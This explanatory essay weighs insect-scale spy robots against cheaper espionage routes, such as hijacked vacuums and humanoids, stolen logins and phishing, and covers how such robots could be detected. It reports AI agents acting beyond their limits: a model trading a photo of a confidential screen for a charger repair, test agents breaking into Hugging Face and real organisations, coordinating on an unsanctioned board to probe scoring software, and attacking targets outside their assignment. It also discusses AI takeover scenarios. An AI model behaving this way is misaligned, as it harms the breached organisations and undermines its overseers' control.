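One extra test in Butter-Bench was close to spying. The researchers made the models believe that the robot's battery was running low and its charger was broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen. Its accompanying message described the screen as showing an email inbox, and Sharrock and colleagues note that the model may not have understood that the document was confidential.

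These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones have improved quickly at connecting to unfamiliar machines. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who weren't robotics experts tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The four with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the four without it finished six. In the project's second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. In under 10 minutes, the model finished the four that both teams had completed, compared with about 3 hours for the team with Claude and 6 for the team without.

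Opus 4.7 still couldn't make the robot dog bring back the ball, because it couldn't nudge the ball accurately enough. A researcher also had to plug a laptop into the dog, type the first instruction and approve each command. An AI spying in secret would have nobody to set up its robot or pick it up when it fell over.

### Making the robot

The MIT robot's sensors and processor are all commercially available chips. Its circuit boards are custom designs, but electronics factories routinely make boards from a customer's files.

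The body, wings and muscles make up 81% of the robot's weight, and nobody sells them as standard parts. Each muscle consists of thin layers of soft rubber and electrodes rolled into a cylinder a few millimetres long. University laboratories in the United States and China make most of the best-known robots of this kind, often with government or military money.

The main text of the MIT paper does not give the robot's price, the failure rate of its parts or the working life of its muscles. The robot needs four working muscles. If 80% of finished muscles worked (an invented figure) and the makers installed them untested, all four would work in only about 41% of robots. The makers could avoid this by testing each muscle before installing it, so a low success rate would make the robots more expensive but not impossible to build.

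The muscles' working life is hard to judge from the published flights. A muscle that beats 330 times a second beats about 1.2 million times in an hour. The flights in the paper total a little over four minutes, or more than 80,000 beats, possibly spread over several robots. A spying trip limited by today's batteries would need fewer beats than that. Practice would wear the muscles out much faster, because an AI learning to steer a new robot might need hundreds of flights.

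### Could other robots build it?

An AI that controlled robot arms might not need laboratory staff, but its chance of success depends heavily on the task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 controls a real robot using ready-made tools. The system succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve tasks, and in 94 when the robot couldn't recover automatically from errors.

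Less favourable tests give much worse results. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) tested three leading models on a set of realistic simulated jobs, and all three failed every job. On 25 easier tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 24% of the time. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that these models also act much more slowly than software trained specifically to move robots, because each decision requires a round trip to the AI company's servers.

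Few existing factories could make an insect-scale robot without people. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, most industrial robots follow fixed scripts or have a human operator. Anthropic's index of robot work estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of them. An AI could perhaps take over a suitable robot arm, but people would still have to supply the materials, replace broken tools and set up the equipment that rolls the robot's artificial muscles.

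### The people an AI would need

The table lists where an AI would need human help with a robot like MIT's, assuming that the battery problem had been solved.

| Step | Who would have to help | Would they have to know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Making muscles and wings | Researchers with the right skills and equipment | No, though they would know what the robot can do |
| Making circuit boards | An ordinary electronics factory | No |
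| Assembling, test-flying and repairing the robot | A skilled technician | Not the target, but they would see the camera |
| Photographing the office for a map | A visitor or employee, unless pictures already exist | They would know that somebody wants pictures of that office |
| Carrying the robot to the building | A courier | No, if it stays in its package |
| Putting it near the desk | Somebody with access to the room | They would probably suspect |
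| Keeping a receiver nearby | Anyone willing to leave a phone there | No |
| Collecting or recharging the robot | Somebody with access to the room | They would probably suspect |

The builders might not find a request to add a camera strange, since Zewe's announcement mentions industrial surveillance as a possible use for the MIT robot. It would be much harder to give someone an innocent reason for leaving a tiny flying robot behind a colleague's desk.

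A larger drone could replace the courier for part of the journey. Even a small quadcopter can carry a one-gram robot to a windowsill, and AI models can already fly quadcopters. But the robot would still have to get through the window and find the desk on its own, in moving air and while errors in its position estimate built up.

A state already has most of these people. It can fund the laboratory, tell its staff the truth, bind them to secrecy and send a trained officer into the building. AI would mainly help it steer the robots and analyse the recordings.

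An AI agent acting alone would have to find money, suppliers and helpers, and any supplier or helper could cheat it or go to the police. To illustrate with invented numbers, if six people help and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting something odd, there is only a 53% chance that nobody does. The agent would be in a much stronger position if a robotics laboratory had already put it in charge of ordering parts and scheduling tests, because staff would be used to following its instructions.

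### Would more advanced AI remove these limits?

Some researchers expect the need for human workers to disappear. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate machines, and that robots would then be cheap compared with people. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Factories could then make the robots that work in them, as well as robots to build more factories.

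To estimate how fast this could go, Binder uses official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. The calculation suggests that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. It assumes no new technology apart from an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to this.

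Binder also expects a slow start. Machine tools would be scarce at first and electricity generation would take about four years to double, so robot production would take several years to reach tens of millions of units.

One common objection is that people would still have to do some of the work. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This answer is good for a whole economy but less helpful for a single product. If nobody can make a battery light enough for the robot to fly, extra workers in other factories won't solve that problem.

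Binder's argument that hardware is not the main obstacle also applies poorly to insect-scale robots. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, so machines can clearly do skilled work under competent control. But even with a skilled person controlling it, no published insect-scale robot can fly across an office, film a keyboard and send back the video on its own power. Doubling the number of factories would produce more copies of a robot that can't do the job. Spying this way requires a better robot, so the threat depends on how much AI speeds up engineering.

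Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up physical engineering considerably. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes a system called ENPIRE, in which AI coding agents run a robot, check the result, reset the scene and improve the software without waiting for a person. The resulting software succeeded 99% of the time at fiddly jobs such as organising a box of pins. If a laboratory could automate its tests of tiny wings and muscles in the same way, it could run them day and night.

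But physical tests don't speed up as easily as thinking does. If designing takes a share d of a project's time, building and testing take the rest, and AI makes designing s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − d) + d / s)

If design and physical testing each take half of a project's time, speeding up design 100 times makes the whole project only about twice as fast. If the AI also learned enough from each test to need only a tenth as many, the project would go about 18 times faster. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many physical tests a very capable AI could avoid through better simulation or better choice of experiments.

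The MIT team's trouble with vibrating circuit boards suggests that small robots need many such tests. Suppliers can also limit a design, as they did for the butterfly robot, whose motors and batteries came only in certain sizes. An AI could design a better motor in an afternoon but might then wait weeks for a factory to make it.

Better artificial muscles and circuits could reduce the energy that flying insect-sized robots waste, but even a perfect design would need a minimum amount of power to hover.

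Anthropic's 2025 report on Project Fetch treats the delay from physical testing as an open question, and distinguishes controlling existing hardware from designing and building new hardware. AI has made fast progress with existing hardware, but there is much less evidence that it can design and build new machines.

If automation spreads as Binder expects, states would probably benefit first, because they can pay for the laboratories and factories. Binder points out that a state with automated industry would need no defence workers to build its weapons. It would need none to build spy robots either, so fewer people could leak the plan. A lone AI agent would still have to get its order past the factory's owner and any AI the owner used to check orders.

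## Does an AI have easier ways to get the same information?

An AI would nearly always have easier ways to get the same information. If it wanted the employee's password, it could buy it from criminals, trick the employee into revealing it, or listen through a device the employee already owns. None of these methods requires a robotics laboratory or someone to leave a machine behind a desk. A tiny robot is worth the trouble mainly for secrets that people keep away from networks, phones and cameras.

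### Household robots

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it exchanged data with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that the servers gave him owner-level access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video from strangers' homes, switch on the microphones and compile floor plans.

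His software collected more than 100,000 messages from the vacuums in nine minutes, according to DroneXL (2026). Using one vacuum's serial number, he could find it, see that it was cleaning with 80% of its battery left, and draw an accurate floor plan of the home. DJI encrypted the data on its way to the servers, but this didn't protect it from someone the servers already accepted as an authorized user.

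DJI's public statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, says the company found the flaw itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it, and saw no evidence that anyone had misused the data. A DJI spokesperson told the technology site The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw, but Azdoufal then showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's own test unit, were still sending him data. DJI issued fixes on 8 and 10 February. A week later, at least one other flaw was still open, and The Verge agreed not to describe it because it was so serious. DJI is paying Azdoufal $30,000, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

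A hijacked robot vacuum has most of what the robot fly lacks. It recharges itself, it has an internet connection and a map of the building, and nobody wonders why it's there. Its camera sits a few centimetres above the floor, so it couldn't see a keyboard on a desk, but its microphone could pick up a phone call or a conversation.

The main drawback is that the attacker can't choose the victims. If the 24 countries have 300 million homes (an invented figure), about one home in 43,000 had an exposed vacuum. An attacker looking for any interesting household could choose from 7,000, but the home of one particular employee would almost certainly not be among them.

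A flaw in a more popular product would expose many more people. Lichtenberg cites an estimate that 54 million American households, about two in five, had at least one smart-home device in 2020.

### Humanoid robots

Some robots send data to their makers even when nobody has hijacked them. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. It carries a high-definition colour camera, two microphones, a laser scanner and a satellite positioning receiver.

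On 9 September 2025, the researchers recorded ten minutes of data sent by a G1 robot. Every five minutes, without notifying its operator, the robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes to servers that the researchers say are in China. The reports covered the battery, the robot's tilt, the force and temperature in every joint, active services, and processor load.

None of this is a picture or a sound recording. The researchers acknowledge that their inspection was too limited to confirm whether the robot sent audio or video to anyone. They found that its microphones recorded continuously, with no light or sound to warn people nearby, and that it had software for streaming its camera to the cloud. Mayoral-Vilches's *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the full report on the robot, calls the evidence "unequivocal" and the robots "trojan horses", but it still claims only that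 the robot is capable of sending sound and video.

Two of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes averages about 0.12 kilobits a second, but the researchers measured 1,030 kilobits a second on the connection to one of the servers. That is more than 8,000 times as much, and enough for compressed video. Perhaps the rest of the traffic was data they couldn't read, or the higher figure describes a short burst. Until this is settled, the study is only weak evidence that the G1 spies on people, though it is good evidence that the robot sends data about itself.

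Anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of the G1 through a flaw shared by several other Unitree models. The team also ran an AI agent on the robot's own computer. The agent identified which of the manufacturer's servers it could reach and prepared an attack on them. It never broke in, because the servers rejected its anonymous logins and the researchers did not carry out the remaining attempts, for ethical reasons.

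Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI security software the paper recommends, so the company has a reason to stress the danger. But the researchers also rate the G1's security as the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, other robots may be easier to take over.

A humanoid robot is easy to see, but it doesn't need to hide if the company bought it to carry boxes. People would be much less likely to notice somebody else listening through it than to notice it walking into the wrong room.

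### Phones, webcams and smart glasses

Phones are an even better source of this information. A phone filming in high definition at 30 frames a second captures about 650 times as many pixels a second as the University of Washington's beetle camera at its fastest. The phone's owner charges it every night and takes it into meetings. It also has its own internet connection, so an AI agent on another continent wouldn't need a receiver nearby.

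The phone spends much of the day in a pocket or face down on a table, where its camera captures nothing useful, but its microphone still works. So does the microphone in the employee's laptop, which is a few centimetres from the keys.

Other cameras can be useful without a view of the hands or the screen. Orenbach and Wool describe a system that films people from behind and infers their PINs from changes in their arm posture. It identified 83.1% of the PINs within three attempts. A camera high on an office wall might already have that view. Orenbach and Wool also mention attacks that use the motion sensors in a smartwatch or the eye movements of a person's avatar in a video call. PINs have only four to six digits, so these results don't carry over directly to passwords.

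Smart glasses need a person to wear them near the target, but a visitor in glasses attracts less attention than a machine on a shelf. More than 7 million pairs of Meta's glasses were sold in 2025. A white light on the frame blinks during recording, and Orenbach and Wool left it uncovered in their password experiment. They didn't test a feature Meta introduced in 2026, which disables the camera if somebody covers the light.

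Taking over someone's phone can be hard. An up-to-date phone is far better protected than the vacuum servers were, and recent models show a small dot on the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone. A state with a large budget may be able to get around both protections, but an amateur would probably have more luck with an old webcam whose owner never changed the password.

### Stealing a login over the network

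Most thieves steal data without recording anyone typing. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, using data from police forces, insurers, law firms and security companies. In 31% of the breaches, attackers got in through a software flaw.

Attackers first got in with stolen logins in 13% of breaches and through deception in 16%, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026*. The data covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, so 13% is about 2,900. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39% of breaches, or about 8,600, involved misused logins at some stage, including after attackers had got in another way.

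Such statistics include only breaches that somebody found, and a spy who photographed a note and left might never appear in them. But they show that attackers have cheap methods that often work.

One such method is an infostealer, malware that copies the logins saved on a computer. The security company SpyCloud recovered data from 13.2 million infections in 2025, with an average of 50 logins each. SpyCloud sells protection against this kind of theft, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Criminals then sell the access, for about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's account, according to Verizon's report. The CIA's dragonfly project cost a little over a million dollars in today's money, enough to buy access to about 1,400 ordinary accounts.

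Infostealers also copy session cookies, small files that prove to a website that somebody has already logged in. A thief with a valid cookie may not need the password or the employee's physical security key. A cookie is more useful for getting into an account than a robot's video of the employee typing the password, because the video wouldn't get the thief past a login page that also asks for the key.

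Attackers can also get information through deception, such as by sending a fake text message or phoning an employee and pretending to be the company's help desk. SecurityWeek reports that lures sent to phones succeed 40% more often than emails. According to SpyCloud, this figure compares how often people clicked, which comes before handing over a password.

Deception has the advantage that an attacker can try many people at little cost. Suppose a company has 200 employees and each has a 2% chance of falling for a message, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

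1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A robot would watch only one desk, while a message can go to every employee. But messaging everyone is more likely to alert the company. If each of about 200 employees has a 1% chance of reporting the message, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them does. An attacker who needs to stay hidden for months might therefore contact only a few carefully chosen people.

AI has mostly made these familiar methods faster. For the 2026 report, Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 attackers whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing its models. According to SpyCloud, the median attacker used AI for 15 known techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare or new. However, Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the breach data ends before the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

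People sometimes give an AI information it would otherwise have to steal. SpyCloud reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of employees reach AI services on those devices through non-company accounts. More than 15% have installed unauthorised AI browser add-ons, which often collect what the user is viewing, including pages on internal systems. Similarly, in the AI 2027 scenario, officials tell the AI nearly everything while asking for its advice.

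### AI agents that broke into real organisations

Several AI agents have already entered systems without authorisation. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time and was supposed to have isolated them.

In its August 2026 report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's view, the main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring software worked. So the agents used the network to look for information that their task hadn't given them.

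At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated hacking task with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

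In all these cases, testers had assigned the agents to hack, so the results don't show how often an office assistant would start hacking on its own. They are still much better evidence about AIs that act without permission than anything in robotics. Agents have broken into the computer systems of several real organisations, while no one has reported an AI agent building or ordering a spy robot.

People also direct AI agents to do this. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes that the 2026 report was the first to cover a documented attack that AI carried out for a state.

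### Hiring or deceiving people

An AI that needs something done in the physical world can pay a person to do it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some early offers: $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place, $5 for photos of things an AI might find confusing, and a request to collect a registered package from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

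The website has since grown, at least in the number of people looking for work. On its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles and suggests sending someone to inspect a shop front, collect a package or document an event. In its company profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman describes live projects, including gathering data for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by an AI.

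There are far fewer jobs than workers. Banyan Hill's *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, an investment newsletter, reports fewer than 12,000 tasks when perhaps 500,000 people had signed up, or about one task for every 40 people. It says AI agents posted these tasks, but it also cites research on 303 listings in which only about 32% came through software. Some of those may still have come from a person who told an agent what to post. The median pay was about $25.

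A WIRED reporter looked for work on RentAHuman for two days and earned nothing, as he recounts in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), which Ars Technica reprinted. In October, Pérez Colomé still called the site's success "symbolic for now" in *Hire a human* (2026).

Hired people could still fill some of the roles in the robot plan, such as the courier's, but their help also weakens the case for using a robot. Anyone who can leave a robot behind the employee's desk could instead leave an ordinary recorder with a bigger battery and a better microphone, or photograph the sticky note with their own phone. The robot is only useful if the helper can get near the room but not into it, or if guards would find an ordinary device.

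An AI may be able to get information without paying for it, because an employee who believes the help desk is calling may read out a code or approve a login. Attackers used invented stories like this in 6% of the breaches in Verizon's data, according to SpyCloud, and a program that speaks convincingly could make such calls all day.

Hired people might also go to the police, and a hiring website keeps records of messages and payments. A person who will collect a parcel for $25 may want much more to enter an office and photograph someone's desk, or may well refuse at any price.

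### Does a dangerous AI need robots at all?

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) makes the best-known case that an AI wouldn't need robots to be a threat. It first argues that training an AI takes so much computing power that whoever builds the first one with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

If these copies worked together against people, they could earn money, break into computer systems and do research. They could also win human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and operate machines remotely. On this view, an AI could use money and persuasion to overcome the inconvenience of having no body.

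The opposing argument starts with the AI's dependence on people, who for now provide all the electricity, cooling and spare parts its servers need. If they discover that the AI is hostile, they can stop. An AI that wanted to stay in power for years would therefore need machines that can maintain its computers, or people willing to keep doing so. In the Asterisk debate, Timothy Lee doubts that AI will ever be able to run the necessary factories and mines by itself.

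Karnofsky accepts part of this, since his scenario has the AIs setting up servers where people can't easily attack them, which takes some physical control. The disagreement is mostly about how hard that control would be to get and whether people would notice in time.

Karnofsky's argument is clearly stronger when it comes to stealing a password, because the theft can be over in minutes and the AI doesn't have to survive a power cut afterwards. An AI seriously needs machines only when it has to hold on to something. Even then, it needs robots that can replace a failed power supply or drive a lorry, which a robot fly can't do.

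### Where a small robot could still be useful

A spy would choose the robot if it offered a better return than the alternatives. If V is the value of the secret, p the chance of getting it and c the cost, this means

p(robot) × V − c(robot) > p(other) × V − c(other)

Suppose a stolen login costs $700 and has a 30% chance of leading to the secret, while the robot costs $1 million and has a 1% chance (the chances and the robot's cost are invented). The robot is then the worse choice for any secret, because it costs more and is less likely to work. If there is no other way to get the secret, the robot is worth using when the secret is worth more than $100 million, since a 1% chance of getting it is then worth more than the robot's cost. Few companies have a secret that valuable, but a state might easily put a higher value on an enemy's war plans.

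**Air-gapped computers** are deliberately kept off every outside network. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some power station operators use them, and cryptocurrency companies may keep the keys to large sums on them. Filming the password would achieve little, because the thief could not log in from outside. The robot would have to film the screen, or record a side channel such as the flickering power light described earlier.

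There are ways to reach even isolated computers without a spy robot. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, probably got in on a USB stick that somebody plugged in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that a hijacked humanoid robot could also spread an attack inside an air-gapped site, though they did not try it.

Listening to spoken conversation is probably the best use for a tiny robot. Compressed speech can take as little as 8 kilobits a second, or 3.6 megabytes an hour. The 98-milligram sensor that drones and moths can drop has a radio that sends 33 kilobits a second, so in principle it could carry live speech. It would need a microphone and a chip to compress the sound, and streaming speech would drain its 68-milligram battery far sooner than sending a few short packets an hour.

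A listening robot wouldn't need to fly once it arrived, and it wouldn't need a clear view. But most people talk with a phone on the table, and the phone is an easier target, so the robot is useful only if they leave their phones outside.

Most printed documents began as computer files, which a thief can copy exactly. The exceptions are handwritten notes, old archives and documents typed on an isolated computer. A cleaner with a phone could photograph a whole folder of these, while the beetle camera would have to get very close and the right page would have to be face up.

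Governments hold secret meetings in rooms where phones are banned, and some companies use such rooms to discuss product designs or takeovers. A phone would otherwise be the attacker's best microphone, so the ban makes a robot more attractive. But these rooms often have no windows, and some have walls that block radio signals, so a robot might have to carry its recording out through the door.

It is hard to say how many people work with secrets of this kind. In the late 2010s, about four million Americans, roughly one worker in 40, held a security clearance, but many of them rarely if ever entered a secure room. Espionage was the motive in only 12% of attacks, according to SpyCloud, and most of those spies presumably wanted something on a network. The likely customers for a robot fly are therefore intelligence agencies and perhaps a few companies with very valuable trade secrets.

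An AI agent acting without permission would have less use for an insect-sized spy robot. It would be more likely to want money, computing power or logins, all of which it can get online. It might not be able to learn about a plan to shut it down that way, because people who suspected that an AI was reading their messages would have good reason to meet in person, leave their devices outside and write on paper. As AI gets better at breaking into networks, people may share more secrets this way, which would make a small listening robot more useful, though people this careful would probably also search the room.

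### How the options compare

The table assumes an attacker who wants information from one particular person or office. Except for the prices, the entries for cost and discovery are rough judgements.

| Route | Cost | Reach | Quality of the recording | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-scale robot | Very high; nobody sells one that can do the job | One room, with a receiver or helper nearby | Poor video; sound could be good | High, because it has no innocent reason to be there |
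| Hijacked robot vacuum | Low once somebody has found a flaw | Thousands of homes, but not ones the attacker chooses | Live video from floor level, sound and a floor plan | Low in the home; the maker may notice |
| Hijacked humanoid | Low if the target already owns one | Few buildings so far | High-definition video and sound | Low while it stands still, high if it wanders |
| Phone or webcam | Low for a neglected webcam, high for an up-to-date phone | Nearly everyone, outside rooms that ban phones | Very good sound; video depends on where the camera points | Low to medium |
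| Smart glasses on a helper | A few hundred dollars, plus the helper | Wherever the helper can go | Good enough to narrow down a phone password from up to 1.8 metres | Medium, because a light blinks during recording |
| Stolen login | About $700, or $1,300 for an administrator | Any account that criminals have for sale | Exact copies of files and messages | Medium; companies can spot unusual logins |
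| AI agent that breaks in | Mostly computing time | Connected systems with a flaw | Exact copies of files and messages | Medium to high in the 2026 cases |
| Hired or deceived person | About $25 for a simple errand, far more for a crime | Wherever that person can go | As good as a phone camera, or what the person is told | Medium to high, because people talk and payments leave records |

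## How can such robots be detected, and how can information be protected from them?

An insect-scale robot is easiest to find while it flies or transmits. Once it has landed and only stores what it records, it gives off almost nothing a sensor could detect, and ordinary drone detectors would probably miss it even in flight. Protecting the information itself is more reliable than detecting the robot. Passkeys make this easy for logins, because someone who films a passkey login learns nothing that would let them log in later.

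### Listening for the wings

The MIT robot beats its wings 330 times a second, and a microphone could pick up the hum. If the hum measured 60 decibels from ten centimetres away (an invented figure), in open air it would fall to 40 decibels at one metre, about the level of a quiet office, and to 20 at ten metres.

Software might still detect the robot's hum from across the room, because the hum stays at one pitch while office noise is spread over many. If 40 decibels of noise were spread evenly over 5,000 hertz, a filter ten hertz wide would let through a five-hundredth of it, or about 13 decibels, so the robot's 20-decibel hum would stand out. Detection is harder in a real office, because voices and ventilation are loudest at low pitches, closer to the robot's.

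Bees and mosquitoes wouldn't necessarily set off such an alarm. *Numerical and Experimental Studies on the Micro-Doppler Signatures of Freely Flying Insects* (2022) gives 227 wingbeats a second for a honeybee and 408 for a common mosquito, and the MIT robot's rate falls between them. But a robot with different wings would hum at a different pitch, and the defender wouldn't know which pitch to listen for.

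Some drone detectors already use microphones. According to Brooks (2019), in *Emerging UAS and Counter-UAS Technologies*, a presentation from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, these detectors work at night and don't need a clear view, but they have a short range and are easily disturbed by wind. Range and wind matter less inside a room. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, meaning a drone and its controls.)

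### Watching for it

According to Brooks, a person needs about eight pixels on a drone to recognise it as a threat, while Sandia's experimental software needs only three because it analyses how the pixels change over time. If these figures are pixels across, a person using a camera 1,920 pixels wide could recognise the five-centimetre MIT robot in a scene up to 12 metres wide. For a robot seven millimetres long, about the size of a housefly, the scene could be only 1.7 metres wide, or 4.5 metres with the software.

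An ordinary security camera could therefore film today's robots well enough for software to detect them, though somebody would have to write that software. A robot that has landed is harder to detect. Software could compare a shelf with yesterday's picture of it, but people move things on shelves all day, and the robot might be behind a monitor.

### Listening for its radio

Radio detectors look for the signals that pass between a drone and its operator. They analyse how a signal is transmitted rather than its content, as the US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* explains. *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a webinar by the Department of Homeland Security, describes how detectors compare signals with a library of known drones. These detectors can miss a "dark" drone, which uses an unfamiliar signal or flies itself.

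The University of Washington's beetle camera and the Chinese battery-powered robot both use Bluetooth. In an ordinary office, their signals would be mixed in with those from dozens of headsets, phones and keyboards, but in a room where phones are banned, any Bluetooth signal is suspicious.

The detector also has to be on while the robot is transmitting. At one megabit a second, the robot could send a one-megabyte clip in about eight seconds. A security team that checked the room once a month would almost certainly miss the transmission.

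### What radar can tell about a real insect

A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. If the target moves, the echo comes back at a slightly different frequency, and the size of this Doppler shift is

f = 2v / λ

where v is the target's speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. Beating wings add further shifts at multiples of the wingbeat frequency, a pattern that engineers call micro-Doppler.

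Aldabashi, Williams and colleagues built a radar on a circuit board for about $75 and pointed it at a beehive (*A Machine Learning Integrated 5.8 GHz Continuous Wave Radar for Honeybee Monitoring*). A bee leaving the hive shifted the frequency of the radar echo by 254 hertz, which meant it was flying at about 6.5 metres a second. The MIT robot, at its fastest tested speed of 68 centimetres a second, would shift the echo by about 26 hertz, and its wings would add fainter lines to the spectrum 330 and 660 hertz to either side.

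A radar detected flying bees from two metres away. It detected wingbeats only at closer range, in a test with a bumblebee in a transparent box. Bees crawling on the hive, wind and moving grass all added confusing echoes.

Extending the range is expensive because the signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back:

echo strength ∝ σ / R⁴

Here R is the distance and σ is the radar cross-section, which measures in square metres how strongly the target reflects. A honeybee's cross-section averages one to three square millimetres at this radar's frequency. The radar would need 625 times the power to reach ten metres instead of two, or almost 400 watts instead of 0.63. Alternatively, about 90 of the boards could cover the floor of a room ten metres square for nearly $7,000, though this estimate ignores the room's height.

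A robot may be easier to detect by radar than a bee of the same size because its circuits contain metal. Aldabashi and colleagues calculated that a thin coat of silver would make a four-millimetre wooden ball reflect radar signals about 15 times as strongly. In their experiment, the radar clearly detected only the coated ball.

Higher-frequency radar shows more detail, but so far only at very short range. The 2022 study used a 94-gigahertz radar to measure bees in a tunnel 37.5 centimetres long. Mosquitoes reflected too little of the signal to be measured in the tunnel, so the researchers put them in a glass tube lined up with the beam. Most attempts still failed because the insects flew out of the beam or too far from the radar. Physics World reports that a radar system at Trinity College Dublin can tell bees from wasps with 96% accuracy, but the insects were in a plastic box on top of the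 antenna.

### Why ordinary drone detectors would miss it

A powerful radar can detect insects from much further away. *Micro-UAV Detection and Classification from RF Fingerprints Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2019) gives a conventional aircraft a radar cross-section of about 427 square metres when seen from the side. By the formula above, a radar that could just detect this aircraft from 100 kilometres could detect a bee from 700 to 900 metres, ignoring differences between radars. *Perspectives on terahertz honey bee sensing* describes insect radars that work at distances from several metres to kilometres, which biologists use mostly to measure the height, speed and density of migrating swarms.

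Those radars are used to detect insects in open sky. A drone detector has to filter out insects, birds and rain, or its operator would get too many false alarms. One way to do this is to look for propellers. In *Micro-UAV Detection with a Low-Grazing Angle Millimeter Wave Radar* (2019), the spinning propellers of a common quadcopter gave it a radar pattern quite unlike that of a walking person. Flapping wings produce much lower frequencies than propellers, so a detector that looks for propellers would probably filter out a flapping robot as an animal.

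Even ordinary drones are hard to detect. In one of the DHS tests, a short-range radar located the drone at least once in 65% of flights, and tracked it for 54% of the time the drone was in clear view. Another radar typically took about two minutes to locate a drone already in view. The Chinese robot's battery would have run out by then. A detector on the roof would have no view of a robot inside the building.

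### Finding a robot that has gone quiet

| Method | Robot flying and transmitting | Robot landed and storing its recording |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | May pick out the hum from across a quiet room | Nothing to hear |
| Camera | Sees a small moving object | Sees a small object that wasn't there before, if nothing hides it |
| Radio receiver | Picks up the signal, if it can tell it from others | No transmission to find |
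| Doppler radar | Measures the body and perhaps the wings, from a few metres | No movement, so the echo blends in with the shelf's |
| Search by hand | Very difficult | Works if somebody looks in the right place |

Biologists avoid some of the radar clutter by tagging the insects they track. In *Generalization of navigation memory in honeybees*, researchers followed single bees up to 900 metres away by attaching a 10.5-milligram tag to each one. A diode in the tag returns a signal at twice the radar's frequency. Trees and soil mostly return the original frequency, so the bee stands out.

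Security teams already search for hidden microphones with a hand-held non-linear junction detector, which could also find a robot because the robot's chips contain electronic junctions. The device sends out a radio signal and detects multiples of its frequency coming back from the junctions, even if the electronics are switched off. The operator usually has to bring it within a metre or so, and ordinary office electronics and rusty metal also respond, so checking a furnished room takes hours.

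Listening devices that seldom transmit can stay hidden for a long time. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden seal that hid a microphone with no battery. It worked only while Soviet agents aimed a radio beam at it from outside, and the Americans didn't find it until 1952. A robot that stores video has a weakness the seal didn't have, because the recording must later be transmitted or carried out of the room.

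### Keeping it out of the room

Several existing barriers would stop a small robot. A window screen made for flies has holes one to two millimetres wide, too small for any of the flying robots described so far. A tight seal under a door would stop one that walks. The air curtains over shop entrances also help, because they blow at several metres a second, much faster than the MIT robot has flown using its own sensors.

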